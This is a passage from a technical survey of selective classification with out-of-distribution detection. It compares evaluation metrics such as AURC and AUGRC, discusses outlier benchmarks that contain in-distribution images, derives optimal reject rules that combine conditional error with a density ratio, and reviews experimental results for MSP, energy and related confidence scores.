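Suppose a rejector accepts 90% of ID inputs and 20% of outliers. Its coverage is 89% if 1% of inputs are outliers and 55% if half of them are. A limit on coverage would force the engineer to move the threshold whenever the mixture changed. A minimum TPR of 90% wouldn't, because TPR depends only on ID inputs. The other quantities in the SCOD risk, FPR and the error rate among accepted ID inputs, don't depend on the share of outliers (π) either. Franc and colleagues consider this a notable advantage, because that share is unknown and often changes over time. The engineer can also set the threshold for a minimum TPR using ID data alone.

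But such a limit no longer controls the number of rejections. If 10,000 inputs arrive in a day, the rejector above rejects 1,070 when 1% are outliers and 2,750 when 25% are. Reviewers who can handle 1,500 inputs a day would need a limit on total rejections and would have to accept that it depends on the mixture.

A minimum TPR also counts misclassified ID inputs among those the system should accept. AuSRT favours B in the example because, once the minimum exceeds 75%, the system must accept inputs that it gets wrong. Xia and Bouganis avoid this problem by fixing the recall of *correctly classified* inputs instead. Risk@95, for example, is the risk at the threshold that accepts 95% of these inputs. The engineer can again find this threshold from labelled ID data, but the risk still depends on the share of outliers.

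### Testing for outliers or for failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) raise a wider objection to separate tests in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They note that most papers on OOD detection say their main purpose is to detect classifier failures, but then test whether a score predicts an "outlier" label that does not depend on the classifier's answers. A detector therefore gains from keeping a misclassified ID input, as B does. Tests of misclassification detection almost always use data from the training distribution, so they leave out the failures that researchers expect in deployment.

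Jaeger and colleagues also object to judging confidence scores apart from the classifier. Some confidence methods alter the classifier's training and so change which inputs it gets wrong. If a method made the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to detect, its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions would rise.

Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class. Its AUROC is higher than that of a softmax score averaged over 50 passes through a network with randomly disabled units. But training with disabled units also makes the classifier more accurate, so they recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which counts every accepted error equally and reflects both the classifier and the ranking. On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, the averaged softmax has an AURC of 0.067 and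 ConfidNet has 0.073, so ConfidNet would leave more errors undetected.

For tests with new classes, they propose removing misclassified ID inputs. Methods are then no longer rewarded for keeping those inputs, and the test focuses on the outliers. In the ten-input example, however, A and B would get the same score, because both rank the six correct inputs above the two outliers. The proposal works for a benchmark that tests misclassification separately, as theirs does, but it can't replace a measure of the joint task.

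They also found a numerical error that puts MSP at a disadvantage. Very confident softmax outputs round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, the AUROC for distinguishing right and wrong predictions rose from 0.859 to 0.949 when they switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. Some reported gains over MSP may therefore be due to rounding.

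### The weight of confident mistakes

Jaeger, Lüth and a third co-author later helped revise that paper's recommendation of AURC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted inputs. If only the most confident prediction is wrong, the risk is 100% when the system accepts one input, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. AURC averages all these values.

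Traub and colleagues divide the number of misclassified inputs that the classifier accepts by the number of all inputs, rather than by the number accepted. This gives the generalised risk, the probability that an input is both misclassified and accepted. Its average over coverage is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve.

In a test set of ten, a mistake ranked first adds 0.293 to AURC and a mistake ranked last adds 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1. The same mistakes add 0.10 and 0.01 to AUGRC, a ratio of 10 to 1. If accepted outliers also count as errors, scorer A has an AURC of 0.11 and scorer B has 0.52, a gap of 0.41. Their AUGRC values are 0.10 and 0.22, so A still does better, but the gap is only 0.12.

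For a large test set, AUGRC depends on only two quantities, the classifier's error rate ε and the probability AUROC_f that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a wrong one:

AUGRC = ε · (1 − ε) · (1 − AUROC_f) + ε² / 2

The first term is zero if the ranking is perfect, but the second remains because a system that answers every input also answers the ones it gets wrong. Lowering the error rate without changing the ranking, or improving the ranking without changing the error rate, always improves AUGRC. Traub and colleagues require this of any measure that covers all thresholds, and find that AURC does not satisfy it. In their comparison of 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed how the scores ranked on five of six datasets.

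Selective risk remains useful at a fixed threshold because it measures how often accepted predictions are wrong, which is what a patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know. The generalised risk does not measure this. The criticism concerns averaging over thresholds, so it also applies to AUC-RC and AURR, which both divide by the number of accepted inputs.

### Test outliers that belong to known classes

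Every measure so far assumes that the test outliers really are outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked this in *In or Out?* (2023) for the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. They inspected 400 random images from each set for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Set of supposed outliers | Images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
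| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors affect whole categories, such as "hayfield" in Places, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other images, the known object is incidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of ID images would also accept about 95% of the ID images in Places, so its FPR95 would be roughly 57%.

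These errors penalise better classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is an outlier, with oranges, an in-distribution class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which was scored as accepting an outlier. The weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so this was scored as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from four sets, the FPR95 of both detectors they tried fell, in some cases by more than half. It fell more for the Mahalanobis distance than for MSP on every set, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between them.

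Outlier test sets that contain in-distribution (ID) images distort joint measures. If a classifier correctly labels an image of oranges in such a set, the label counts as an accepted outlier, which is the more heavily weighted mistake at c_fn = 0.75. Xia and Bouganis dropped several sets after finding ID examples in them. Narasimhan and colleagues used Places, Textures and ImageNet-O, among other sources, as outliers for ImageNet, and Franc and colleagues used SSB-hard and Textures. Their results on these sets are probably less reliable than those on cleaner ones.

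Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any with a partly visible ImageNet object and any they were unsure about. Franc and colleagues include NINCO in their tests. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes a larger hand-selected set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

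Fi-ImageNet-1k, the 2026 benchmark described in the previous section, reveals the reverse error, in which ImageNet's own validation images include outliers. If a system rejects the freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray, an ordinary test counts this as rejecting an ID input, and if the system answers "electric ray", the test counts the answer as correct.

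## The optimal rule for rejecting both

Suppose an engineer knew P_in and P_out exactly and had nothing to estimate. SCOD would then have a best classifier and a best rejector, and Narasimhan and colleagues derive both. They first replace the rejection budget with a penalty for rejecting ID inputs:

minimise (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(y ≠ h(x), r(x) = 0) + c_in · P_in(r(x) = 1) + c_out · P_out(r(x) = 0)

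The constant c_in is the weight on rejected ID inputs, and c_out is the weight on accepted outliers. The remaining weight, 1 − c_in − c_out, applies to accepted ID inputs that get a wrong label. Rejecting an outlier incurs no penalty.

### Deriving the rule

The decision on one input does not change what any other input adds to this objective, so we can look for the best decision on each input separately. Take an input x that can occur under P_in, and write e(x) for its conditional error. If the system accepts x and returns the most probable label, x adds

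(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · e(x) + c_out · P_out(x)

Any other label would increase the error term and leave the outlier term unchanged, so the best classifier always returns the most probable label. If the system rejects x, the input adds

c_in · P_in(x)

Rejecting is better when accepting would add more. Dividing both amounts by P_in(x) gives the rule:

reject x when (1 − c_in − c_out) · e(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in

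An input that never occurs under P_in adds c_out · P_out(x) if the system accepts it and nothing if the system rejects it, so the system should reject it.

The best classifier depends on neither the constants nor the outliers. In the ideal case, an engineer therefore loses nothing by training an ordinary classifier first and adding the rejector afterwards.

Both rules from the section on scores are special cases of the optimal rule. When c_out = 0, the density ratio drops out, leaving Chow's rule, e(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in). When c_in + c_out = 1, the conditional error drops out, leaving the density-ratio rule for OOD detection, g(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in).

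### Four inputs

With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, the system rejects an input when 0.5 · e(x) + 0.3 · g(x) is above 0.2.

| Input | e(x) | g(x) | 0.5 · e(x) | 0.3 · g(x) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.055 | accept |
| B | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.030 | 0.255 | reject |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.605 | reject |
| D | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.215 | reject |

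A could be a sharp photograph of a cat, and B the blurred animal from the introduction. C is like the aeroplane that the classifier confidently labels "cat". D could be a slightly blurred photograph of an animal that is probably a dog but may be a fox.

The system rejects D only because the two doubts add up. If D were certain to be a cat or a dog, with g(x) = 0, the system would accept any conditional error up to 0.4, and D's is 0.25. If D's label were certain to be right whenever D is ID, with e(x) = 0, the system would accept any ratio up to 0.67, and D's is 0.3. A system that used 0.4 and 0.67 as two separate thresholds, like the catalytic converter system in the introduction, would accept D.

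The example also shows why the scale of g(x) matters. If an estimator halved every ratio, g(x) would still rank the inputs in the same order, but D's sum would fall to 0.17 and the system would accept D.

Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the rule is a variant of MSP in which the threshold changes with the input. Solving for the largest class probability gives

reject x when max_y P_in(y | x) < 1 − (c_in − c_out · g(x)) / (1 − c_in − c_out)

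With the constants above, the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 · g(x), so the more an input looks like an outlier, the more confident the classifier has to be. A needs a top probability of 66% and has 95%, while D needs 78% and has 75%. C would need 180%, which is impossible. Any input with a ratio above 0.67 would need more than 100%, so the system rejects it however confident the classifier is.

### From a rejection budget to the constants

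An organisation is more likely to know how many inputs its reviewers can handle than to know c_in and c_out. To get from a budget to the constants, Narasimhan and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price for each rejection. They add λ · P_te(r(x) = 1) to the SCOD objective from the introduction. The share of rejected inputs consists of two parts:

P_te(r(x) = 1) = π · P_in(r(x) = 1) + (1 − π) · (1 − P_out(r(x) = 0))

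Here π is again the share of ID inputs. Collecting terms gives an objective of the same form as before, with weight 1 − c_fn on accepted errors, λπ on rejected ID inputs and c_fn − λ(1 − π) on accepted outliers. The rule becomes

reject x when (1 − c_fn) · e(x) + (c_fn − λ(1 − π)) · g(x) > λπ

Once the user has chosen c_fn, only λ remains. The engineer estimates e(x) and g(x) once, tries several values of λ, and keeps the best rejector that stays within the budget, without retraining any network. This requires knowing π, which Narasimhan and colleagues assume in their experiments. They suggest that companies may be able to estimate it from logged data.

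Two details of the paper can mislead someone who implements the rule. The formulas for c_in and c_out above match the paper's derivation, but its list of experimental settings swaps them. The three weights add up to 1 only when π is one half. For any other π, the weight on e(x) is still 1 − c_fn, so computing it as 1 − c_in − c_out would give the wrong rule.

Multiplying the rule by P_in(x) and rearranging makes the role of λ clearer:

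reject x when ((1 − c_fn) · e(x) · P_in(x) + c_fn · P_out(x)) / P_te(x) > λ

The left-hand side is how much rejecting x lowers the objective per unit of budget used. The best rejector therefore rejects inputs in descending order of this value until the budget runs out. The multiplier λ is the value at which it stops.

This example uses the three kinds of picture from the section on scores, adds a conditional error for each, and sets c_fn to 0.5. The last two columns give the value of a rejection for two different mixtures.

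| Pictures | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | e(x) | g(x) | Value if 20% of inputs are outliers | Value if 80% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp animals | 70% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Blurred animals | 25% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Full of sky | 5% | 80% | 0.10 | 16 | 2.01 | 0.62 |

When 20% of the inputs are outliers, sky pictures make up 20% of the stream and blurred pictures 23%. With a budget of 20%, the system rejects all sky pictures and nothing else, and with a budget of 43% it rejects the blurred ones too.

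A budget of 30% is harder to meet. If the rejector knows only which kind of picture it has, lowering λ past 0.54 makes the share of rejected inputs jump from 20% to 43%, so no threshold gives 30%. To rule out such jumps, Narasimhan and colleagues assume that the class probabilities and densities change continuously with the input. (The rejector printed in their proof differs from the one in their derivation of the constants, but the argument for a suitable λ is the same.) Continuity makes jumps unlikely but still possible, because e(x) and g(x) may be constant over a whole region. When the distributions are discrete, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using the λ that comes closest to the budget. The system could meet the budget exactly by rejecting every sky picture and randomly rejecting blurred pictures, each with probability 10/23.

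### When the weight on the density ratio turns negative

The order is different in the last column of the table, where 80% of the inputs are outliers and rejecting a blurred picture is worth more than rejecting a sky picture. With a budget of 10%, the best rejector rejects only blurred pictures and accepts every sky picture, although 98% of the sky pictures in this stream are outliers. Here λ is 0.735, so the weight on g(x) is 0.5 − 0.8 · 0.735 = −0.088. Because this weight is negative, a higher density ratio now favors accepting the input.

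This happens because c_fn weights rates, not individual inputs. With c_fn at 0.5 and four times as many outliers as ID inputs, one accepted misclassification counts as much as four accepted outliers. Rejecting a picture with a 40% chance of being a mislabelled animal is therefore a better use of the budget than rejecting an input that is certain to be an outlier.

In general, the weight on g(x) is negative when λ is above c_fn / (1 − π), which is the value of rejecting a certain outlier. This can happen only if outliers make up a larger share of the inputs than c_fn. The budget must also be too small to cover all inputs with a conditional error above

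c_fn · π / ((1 − c_fn) · (1 − π))

which is 0.25 in the example. With c_fn = 0.75, as in most of the experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, outliers would have to make up more than 75% of the inputs, and one of their test mixtures has 99%. Their general rule assumes that c_out lies between 0 and 1, so it does not cover this case. In particular, its instruction to reject every input that never occurs under P_in no longer holds.

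A user who finds this behaviour absurd probably wants to count inputs rather than use rates. Setting c_fn to the share of outliers, here 0.8, makes an accepted outlier as bad as an accepted misclassification, and the sky pictures are again rejected first. If each accepted outlier is at least as bad as each accepted misclassification, the weight on g(x) never becomes negative. But setting c_fn this way requires an estimate of the share of outliers, and c_fn must be updated when that share changes.

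### A limit on accepted ID inputs

The total budget is not the only possible constraint. Narasimhan and colleagues argue that, under mild conditions, a limit on any weighted sum of the acceptance and rejection rates leads to a rule of the same form. If the limit applies only to rejected ID inputs, for example, the rule is

reject x when (1 − c_fn) · e(x) + c_fn · g(x) > λ

and π has disappeared. The limit that Xia and Bouganis place on the recall of correctly classified inputs also leads to a weighted sum. Accepting x then earns a credit of λ · (1 − e(x)), which changes the weight on e(x) to 1 − c_fn + λ.

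Franc and colleagues work out the case of a minimum TPR in full. They minimise the SCOD risk from the previous section, which is (1 − α) times the error rate among accepted ID inputs plus α times the FPR, while accepting at least a share tpr_min of the ID inputs. They prove that the system should accept the inputs with the lowest values of

s(x) = e(x) + (α · tpr_min / (1 − α)) · g(x)

(They write r(x) for the first term.) If α = 1, the score is g(x) alone.

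The result also covers losses other than right or wrong. If a system estimates a person's age, for example, the loss may be the size of the error in years. The term e(x) then becomes the expected loss. The best classifier for ID data, called the Bayes classifier, returns the label with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most probable label.

The formula for the score comes from rewriting the risk with the TPR fixed at tpr_min. An optimal rejector can accept exactly this share of ID inputs, because if it accepted more, scaling down all its acceptance probabilities by the same factor would leave the error rate among accepted inputs unchanged and could not raise the FPR. The error rate is then the share of ID inputs that are accepted and misclassified, divided by tpr_min. Multiplying the whole risk by tpr_min / (1 − α) therefore gives the average over ID inputs of s(x) times the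 probability of acceptance. To minimize this average, the system accepts the ID inputs with the lowest scores until it reaches the share tpr_min.

With α = 0.4 and tpr_min = 0.9, the weight on g(x) is 0.6, and inputs A to D have scores of 0.11, 0.51, 1.21 and 0.43. Dividing the earlier rule by 0.5 gives the same scores, with a threshold of 0.4. But the engineer now finds the threshold by checking how many ID inputs pass, instead of deriving it from c_in.

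Inputs with the same score can again make a fixed threshold suboptimal. In the example with three kinds of picture, sharp animals have the lowest score and supply 70 of the required 90 percentage points. Blurred animals come next and could supply 25, but only 20 are needed. The optimal rejector accepts each blurred picture with a probability of 0.8, which gives a SCOD risk of 0.131. Accepting all of them would raise the risk to 0.152. Franc and colleagues therefore allow the rejector to randomise at the threshold. With real photographs, exact ties are usually so rare that a fixed threshold is enough.

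The same score remains optimal for a classifier worse than the Bayes classifier, provided that e(x) is the error probability of the classifier in use. This matters in practice because no trained network is exactly the Bayes classifier. But softmax probabilities estimate the chance of each label, so a poorly trained network may also give a poor estimate of its own errors.

### Three models with the same kind of solution

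The same researchers had already compared three formulations in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. Narasimhan and colleagues describe that paper as concurrent with their own, so the two groups arrived at the weighted sum of e(x) and g(x) at about the same time.

**Costs for single inputs.** The user sets a loss ε₁ for rejecting an ID input, ε₂ for labelling an outlier and ε₃ for rejecting an outlier, with ε₂ above ε₃. The system should reject x when

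e(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · ((1 − π) / π) · g(x) > ε₁

The odds that x is an outlier are (1 − π) / π times g(x). The weight (1 − π) / π rises as outliers become more common, whereas the weight in the budget rule can fall below zero. In this model, accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss at a tie, so either choice is fine.

In the introduction's example, every rejection has a loss of 0.6 and every wrong label a loss of 1, so ε₁ and ε₃ are 0.6 and ε₂ is 1. The rule therefore rejects x when e(x) plus 0.4 times the odds that x is an outlier exceeds 0.6. If the system is certain that a picture shows a cat or a dog, it should label even the most blurred animal, whose conditional error is 0.5. With the same conditional error, outlier odds of 0.3 (a 23% chance) raise the sum to 0.62, so the system should abstain.

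A user of this model has to express all the losses in one unit, which is difficult if errors are measured in years of age and rejections in minutes of a reviewer's time.

The user sets a minimum TPR (the share of ID inputs accepted) and a maximum FPR (the share of outliers accepted). Within these limits, the rejector minimises the error rate among accepted ID inputs. The optimal score is e(x) + μ · g(x), where μ depends on the limits and the distributions.

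Part of the proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a rejector accepts some inputs from group A and rejects some from group B, although A has a higher conditional error and a density ratio at least as high. Swapping equal shares of ID inputs between the two groups would leave the TPR unchanged, would not raise the FPR and would reduce the number of errors, so the original rejector was not optimal. A longer exchange argument shows that a straight line separates accepted from rejected inputs when they are plotted by g(x) and e(x).

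Ties need more care here because inputs on the line may need different acceptance probabilities. For a finite set of inputs, linear programming can find these probabilities. With the three kinds of picture, a minimum TPR of 90% and a maximum FPR of 20%, the optimal rejector accepts all sharp pictures, 79% of the blurred ones and 4% of the sky pictures. It could meet both limits without accepting any sky pictures, but an ID picture full of sky is easier to classify than a blurred one, so it uses the remaining FPR allowance to reduce errors on ID inputs. Under an FPR limit, accepting fewer outliers than allowed therefore has no benefit in itself, whereas the SCOD risk adds a penalty for each accepted outlier.

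**Limits on precision and recall.** Recall is another name for TPR, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. Once the TPR is fixed, a minimum precision κ is equivalent to a limit on FPR:

FPR ≤ TPR · π · (1 − κ) / ((1 − π) · κ)

The optimal score therefore has the same form as before. With a TPR of 90% and a minimum precision of 95%, the system can accept up to 18.9% of outliers if they make up a fifth of the inputs, but only 4.7% if they make up half. This model suits a user who cares about the purity of the accepted inputs, but the user must know π.

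### How much the weight matters

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* illustrates the weight μ with artificial data for which the true e(x) and g(x) are known. The inputs are single numbers. The three ID classes have normal distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the outliers have a narrower normal distribution also centred at 3, so most outliers look like typical members of the third class, where the classifier is confident. The table gives the error rate among accepted ID inputs for four ways of choosing μ.

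| Weight μ | Error rate with TPR ≥ 70% and FPR ≤ 20% | Error rate with recall ≥ 70% and precision ≥ 90% | AUROC for outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (conditional error alone) | cannot meet the limits | cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Infinite (density ratio alone) | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| Chosen to suit the limits | 13.3% | 12.9% | 0.88 |

Even when both quantities are known exactly, a fixed weight of 0.2 is one percentage point worse than the best weight. The density ratio alone has the highest AUROC but also the highest error rate among the scores that meet the limits.

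The gains on real images were smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, a weighted sum of an MSP score and nearest-neighbour distance gave an error rate of 0.652% among accepted ID inputs, at a TPR of 80%. MSP alone gave 0.676% and the distance alone 0.665%. The researchers also chose the weight using labelled outliers. Because the possible weights include using either score alone, the sum cannot do worse than either score on the data used to choose the weight.

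### Choosing between the formulations

The formulations differ in what the user must specify and how this determines the weight on g(x). The third column of the table gives that weight when the weight on e(x) is 1.

| Formulation | What the user specifies | Weight on g(x) | Needs the share of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | b_rej, c_fn | (c_fn − λ(1 − π)) / (1 − c_fn) | yes |
| Minimum TPR | tpr_min, α | α · tpr_min / (1 − α) | no |
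| Costs for single inputs | ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | (ε₂ − ε₃) · (1 − π) / π | yes |
| TPR and FPR limits | both limits | μ, found from the limits | no |
| Precision and recall limits | both limits | μ, found from the limits | yes |

Franc and colleagues give an explicit formula for the weight under a minimum TPR, so the engineer can calculate the weight before seeing any data, but still has to estimate g(x). With a total budget, the engineer has to search for λ, and both the weight and the threshold depend on it.

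Under a total budget, the system ranks inputs by the value of rejecting them, and this value does not depend on the size of the budget. If an organisation hires more reviewers, the system keeps rejecting the same inputs and adds the next ones in the ranking. However, a change in the share of outliers can change the ranking, as it did with the blurred and sky pictures.

Under a minimum TPR, changing the share of outliers doesn't affect the order in which inputs are rejected, but changing the minimum can. Suppose α is 0.5, an ambiguous input has e(x) = 0.40 and g(x) = 0.1, and a likely outlier has e(x) = 0.05 and g(x) = 0.6. At a minimum TPR of 90%, their scores are 0.49 and 0.59, so the likely outlier is rejected first. At 50%, their scores are 0.45 and 0.35, so the ambiguous input is rejected first. An engineer who lowers the minimum therefore has to recalculate the scores as well as move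 the threshold.

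## Why one score does not serve both purposes

The optimal rule depends on two quantities, the conditional error e(x) and the density ratio g(x). A rejector with a single score ranks all inputs by that score and applies one threshold. That would be enough if the two quantities always rose and fell together, but an input can be familiar and ambiguous, or unfamiliar and confidently labelled.

### Where energy gets its advantage

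Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200) and used photographs from iNaturalist as outliers. Energy separated ID inputs from outliers better than MSP did, but the advantage almost vanished when they compared the outliers with only the correctly classified ID inputs. The table gives the share of unwanted inputs that each score accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of correctly classified ID inputs.

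| Inputs to reject | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID inputs | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Near-ImageNet-200 (classes similar to the known ones) | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 43.6% | 46.3% |
| iNaturalist | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Textures | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Random noise | 56.8% | 29.1% |
| Colorectal (tissue under a microscope) | 30.3% | 5.0% |

On iNaturalist, MSP and energy accept similar shares of outliers, but energy accepts many more misclassified inputs. This helps energy in an ordinary OOD test, which requires the detector to accept 95% of all ID inputs. The classifier mislabels 19% of ID inputs, so the detector must accept at least 74% of the mislabelled ones. MSP ranks many of these among the outliers, so its threshold has to be low enough to accept outliers too. Energy ranks them closer to the correctly classified inputs, so it can keep a stricter threshold.

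The formulas for energy and MSP suggest why one score does not serve both purposes. Energy equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of MSP, so when two inputs have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower MSP has the higher energy. The sharp cat from the section on scores, with logits of 7 and 3, has an energy of 7.02. An animal with logits of 7 and 6.8 has an MSP of only 0.55 but an energy of 7.60, so it scores as more familiar than the cat despite being ambiguous. Energy still separates right from wrong predictions better than chance because ambiguous inputs usually have lower maximum logits too. Its AUROC on this task is 82%, against 90% for MSP. The feature L1 norm and the Residual, which do not use the classifier's last layer, reach only 48%, no better than guessing.

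The last three rows of the table limit the finding, because energy separates outliers from correct predictions better than MSP does when the outliers look nothing like the training images. Averaged over all nine outlier sets in the experiment, energy accepts 35% of the outliers and MSP accepts 43%.

### Misclassified inputs score like outliers

Cen and colleagues measured the same overlap for image and video classifiers. For images, they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, as outliers. For video, they trained on UCF101 and took outliers from HMDB51, another collection of clips. Each entry below is an AUROC in percent. The joint task is to separate correctly classified inputs from all others.

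| Method | Correct vs. outliers | Correct vs. misclassified | Misclassified vs. outliers | OOD detection | Joint task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (images) | 84.7 | 85.7 | 50.6 | 75.6 | 84.9 |
| ODIN (images) | 88.4 | 80.8 | 64.4 | 81.7 | 86.7 |
| PROSER (images) | 87.0 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| MSP (video) | 88.7 | 88.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 | 88.4 |
| OpenMax (video) | 88.6 | 82.5 | 64.5 | 82.3 | 86.0 |

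PROSER trains the network with artificial outliers, and OpenMax adjusts the class probabilities to reserve some probability for an unknown class. With MSP, a misclassified image is about as likely to score above an outlier as below it. All the methods tested therefore had a higher AUROC on the joint task than on OOD detection.

The OOD column is a weighted average of two others. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

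AUROC for OOD detection = a · (correct vs. outliers) + (1 − a) · (misclassified vs. outliers)

For MSP on images, a is 0.733, which gives 75.6. ODIN, which is specialised for OOD detection, beats MSP by 6 points at that task. By the same formula, more than half of that lead comes from ranking misclassified inputs above outliers, which has no value when the system should reject both. On the joint task, ODIN's lead is under 2 points. PROSER gains almost 4 points at OOD detection and nothing on the joint task. On video, OpenMax is the best of six methods at OOD detection and the second worst at the joint task.

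Cen and colleagues compared the network's features and found that those of misclassified inputs were more similar to those of correctly classified inputs than to those of outliers. They conclude that the scores of misclassified inputs and outliers overlap because of how the scores are computed, not because the network represents the two alike. This is encouraging for methods that use the features as a second source of information.

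### Ten methods on one benchmark

Kim and colleagues compared ten methods with MSP. Most of these methods change the classifier, so the main measure was AURC, with accepted outliers counted as errors. They built two benchmarks, each with near and far outliers. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of related classes, such as flowers. For the smaller benchmark, they trained on two classes from each group and used the other three as near outliers. The larger benchmark used ImageNet-200 as ID data and 200 related ImageNet classes as near outliers. They used pictures of food, objects and places as far outliers, after removing classes that overlapped with the known ones.

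The table shows some of the results on the larger benchmark. Lower is better for AURC and higher for AUROC.

| Method | AURC, ID inputs only | AUROC, near outliers | AUROC, objects | AUROC, food | AURC, joint task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.042 | 77.5% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 0.586 |
| CRL | 0.037 | 78.4% | 84.1% | 80.9% | 0.578 |
| ODIN | 0.045 | 77.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 0.590 |
| ReAct | 0.067 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 68.2% | 0.618 |
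| OpenMax | 0.059 | 75.6% | 88.0% | 67.5% | 0.621 |
| Deep Ensemble | 0.030 | 79.1% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 0.570 |

CRL trains the network to be more confident on examples it has classified correctly more often. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and Deep Ensemble averages the outputs of five networks. ODIN, ReAct and OpenMax were designed to detect outliers, and all three are worse than MSP at ranking errors on ID inputs. Their classifiers are about as accurate as the one used with MSP, so the difference comes from the ranking.

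ReAct and OpenMax have a worse joint AURC partly because they rank ID errors poorly, but also because they are much worse than MSP at rejecting food, and outliers make up more than three quarters of the test inputs. On the smaller benchmark, the outliers instead hide even a large loss on ID errors, because they make up about 88% of the test inputs if all the sets are pooled. OpenMax has more than twice the AURC of MSP on ID inputs there (0.163 against 0.075), yet its joint AURC is slightly lower (0.769 against 0.773, a difference within the variation between training runs).

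Deep Ensemble had the best joint AURC on both benchmarks. It was also the most accurate classifier (84.3% against 81.1% for the single network on the larger benchmark), so its AURC does not show that its confidence score is better. No method improved much on MSP for near outliers.

Training on outliers does not reliably produce a single score that detects both outliers and misclassified inputs. Outlier Exposure trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. *OpenMix* (2023) reports that this does not help identify misclassified inputs, and Cen and colleagues found comparable or worse separation of right and wrong predictions. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Outlier Exposure worsened the AURC on ID inputs from 0.075 to 0.094 on the smaller benchmark but improved it from 0.042 to 0.034 on the larger one, where accuracy also rose by two points.

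### Outliers that leave no trace in the softmax output

Confidence scores have the opposite weakness, and even a classifier that has learned P_in(y | x) perfectly cannot avoid it. Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrate this with ten classes, one of which is missing from the training data. The classifier can only learn the probabilities of the nine known classes given that the input belongs to one of them:

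P_in(y | x) = P_te(y | x) / (1 − u(x))

Here u(x) is the probability that x belongs to the unseen class. If each of the nine known classes has a probability of 0.09, then u(x) is 0.19. If each has 0.01, then u(x) is 0.91. The division removes this difference, and the classifier outputs 1/9 for every known class in both cases. MSP, entropy and any other score computed from the softmax output are therefore the same for both inputs.

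For OOD detection, this is a clear failure. For the joint task it is not, because a system that answers either input will almost certainly be wrong and should reject both. The same argument does cause trouble for the joint task when the softmax output is confident, as in the last two rows here:

| Input | Most likely known class | Other known classes together | Unseen class | MSP | Chance that the answer is wrong |
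|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Inputs 3 and 4 have the same MSP, but the classifier's answer is probably right for input 3 and probably wrong for input 4. Answering input 1 is as bad as answering input 4, but their MSPs are 0.11 and 0.95.

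Another of their examples is one-dimensional, with two classes normally distributed around −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers spread evenly between −10 and 10. The last two columns are based on the optimal rule with the constants from the previous section, which rejects an input when 0.5 · e(x) + 0.3 · g(x) is above 0.2.

| x | MSP | g(x) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
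| 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.31 | reject |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.13 | accept |
| 3 | 0.998 | 1.8 | 0.56 | reject |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 747 | 224 | reject |

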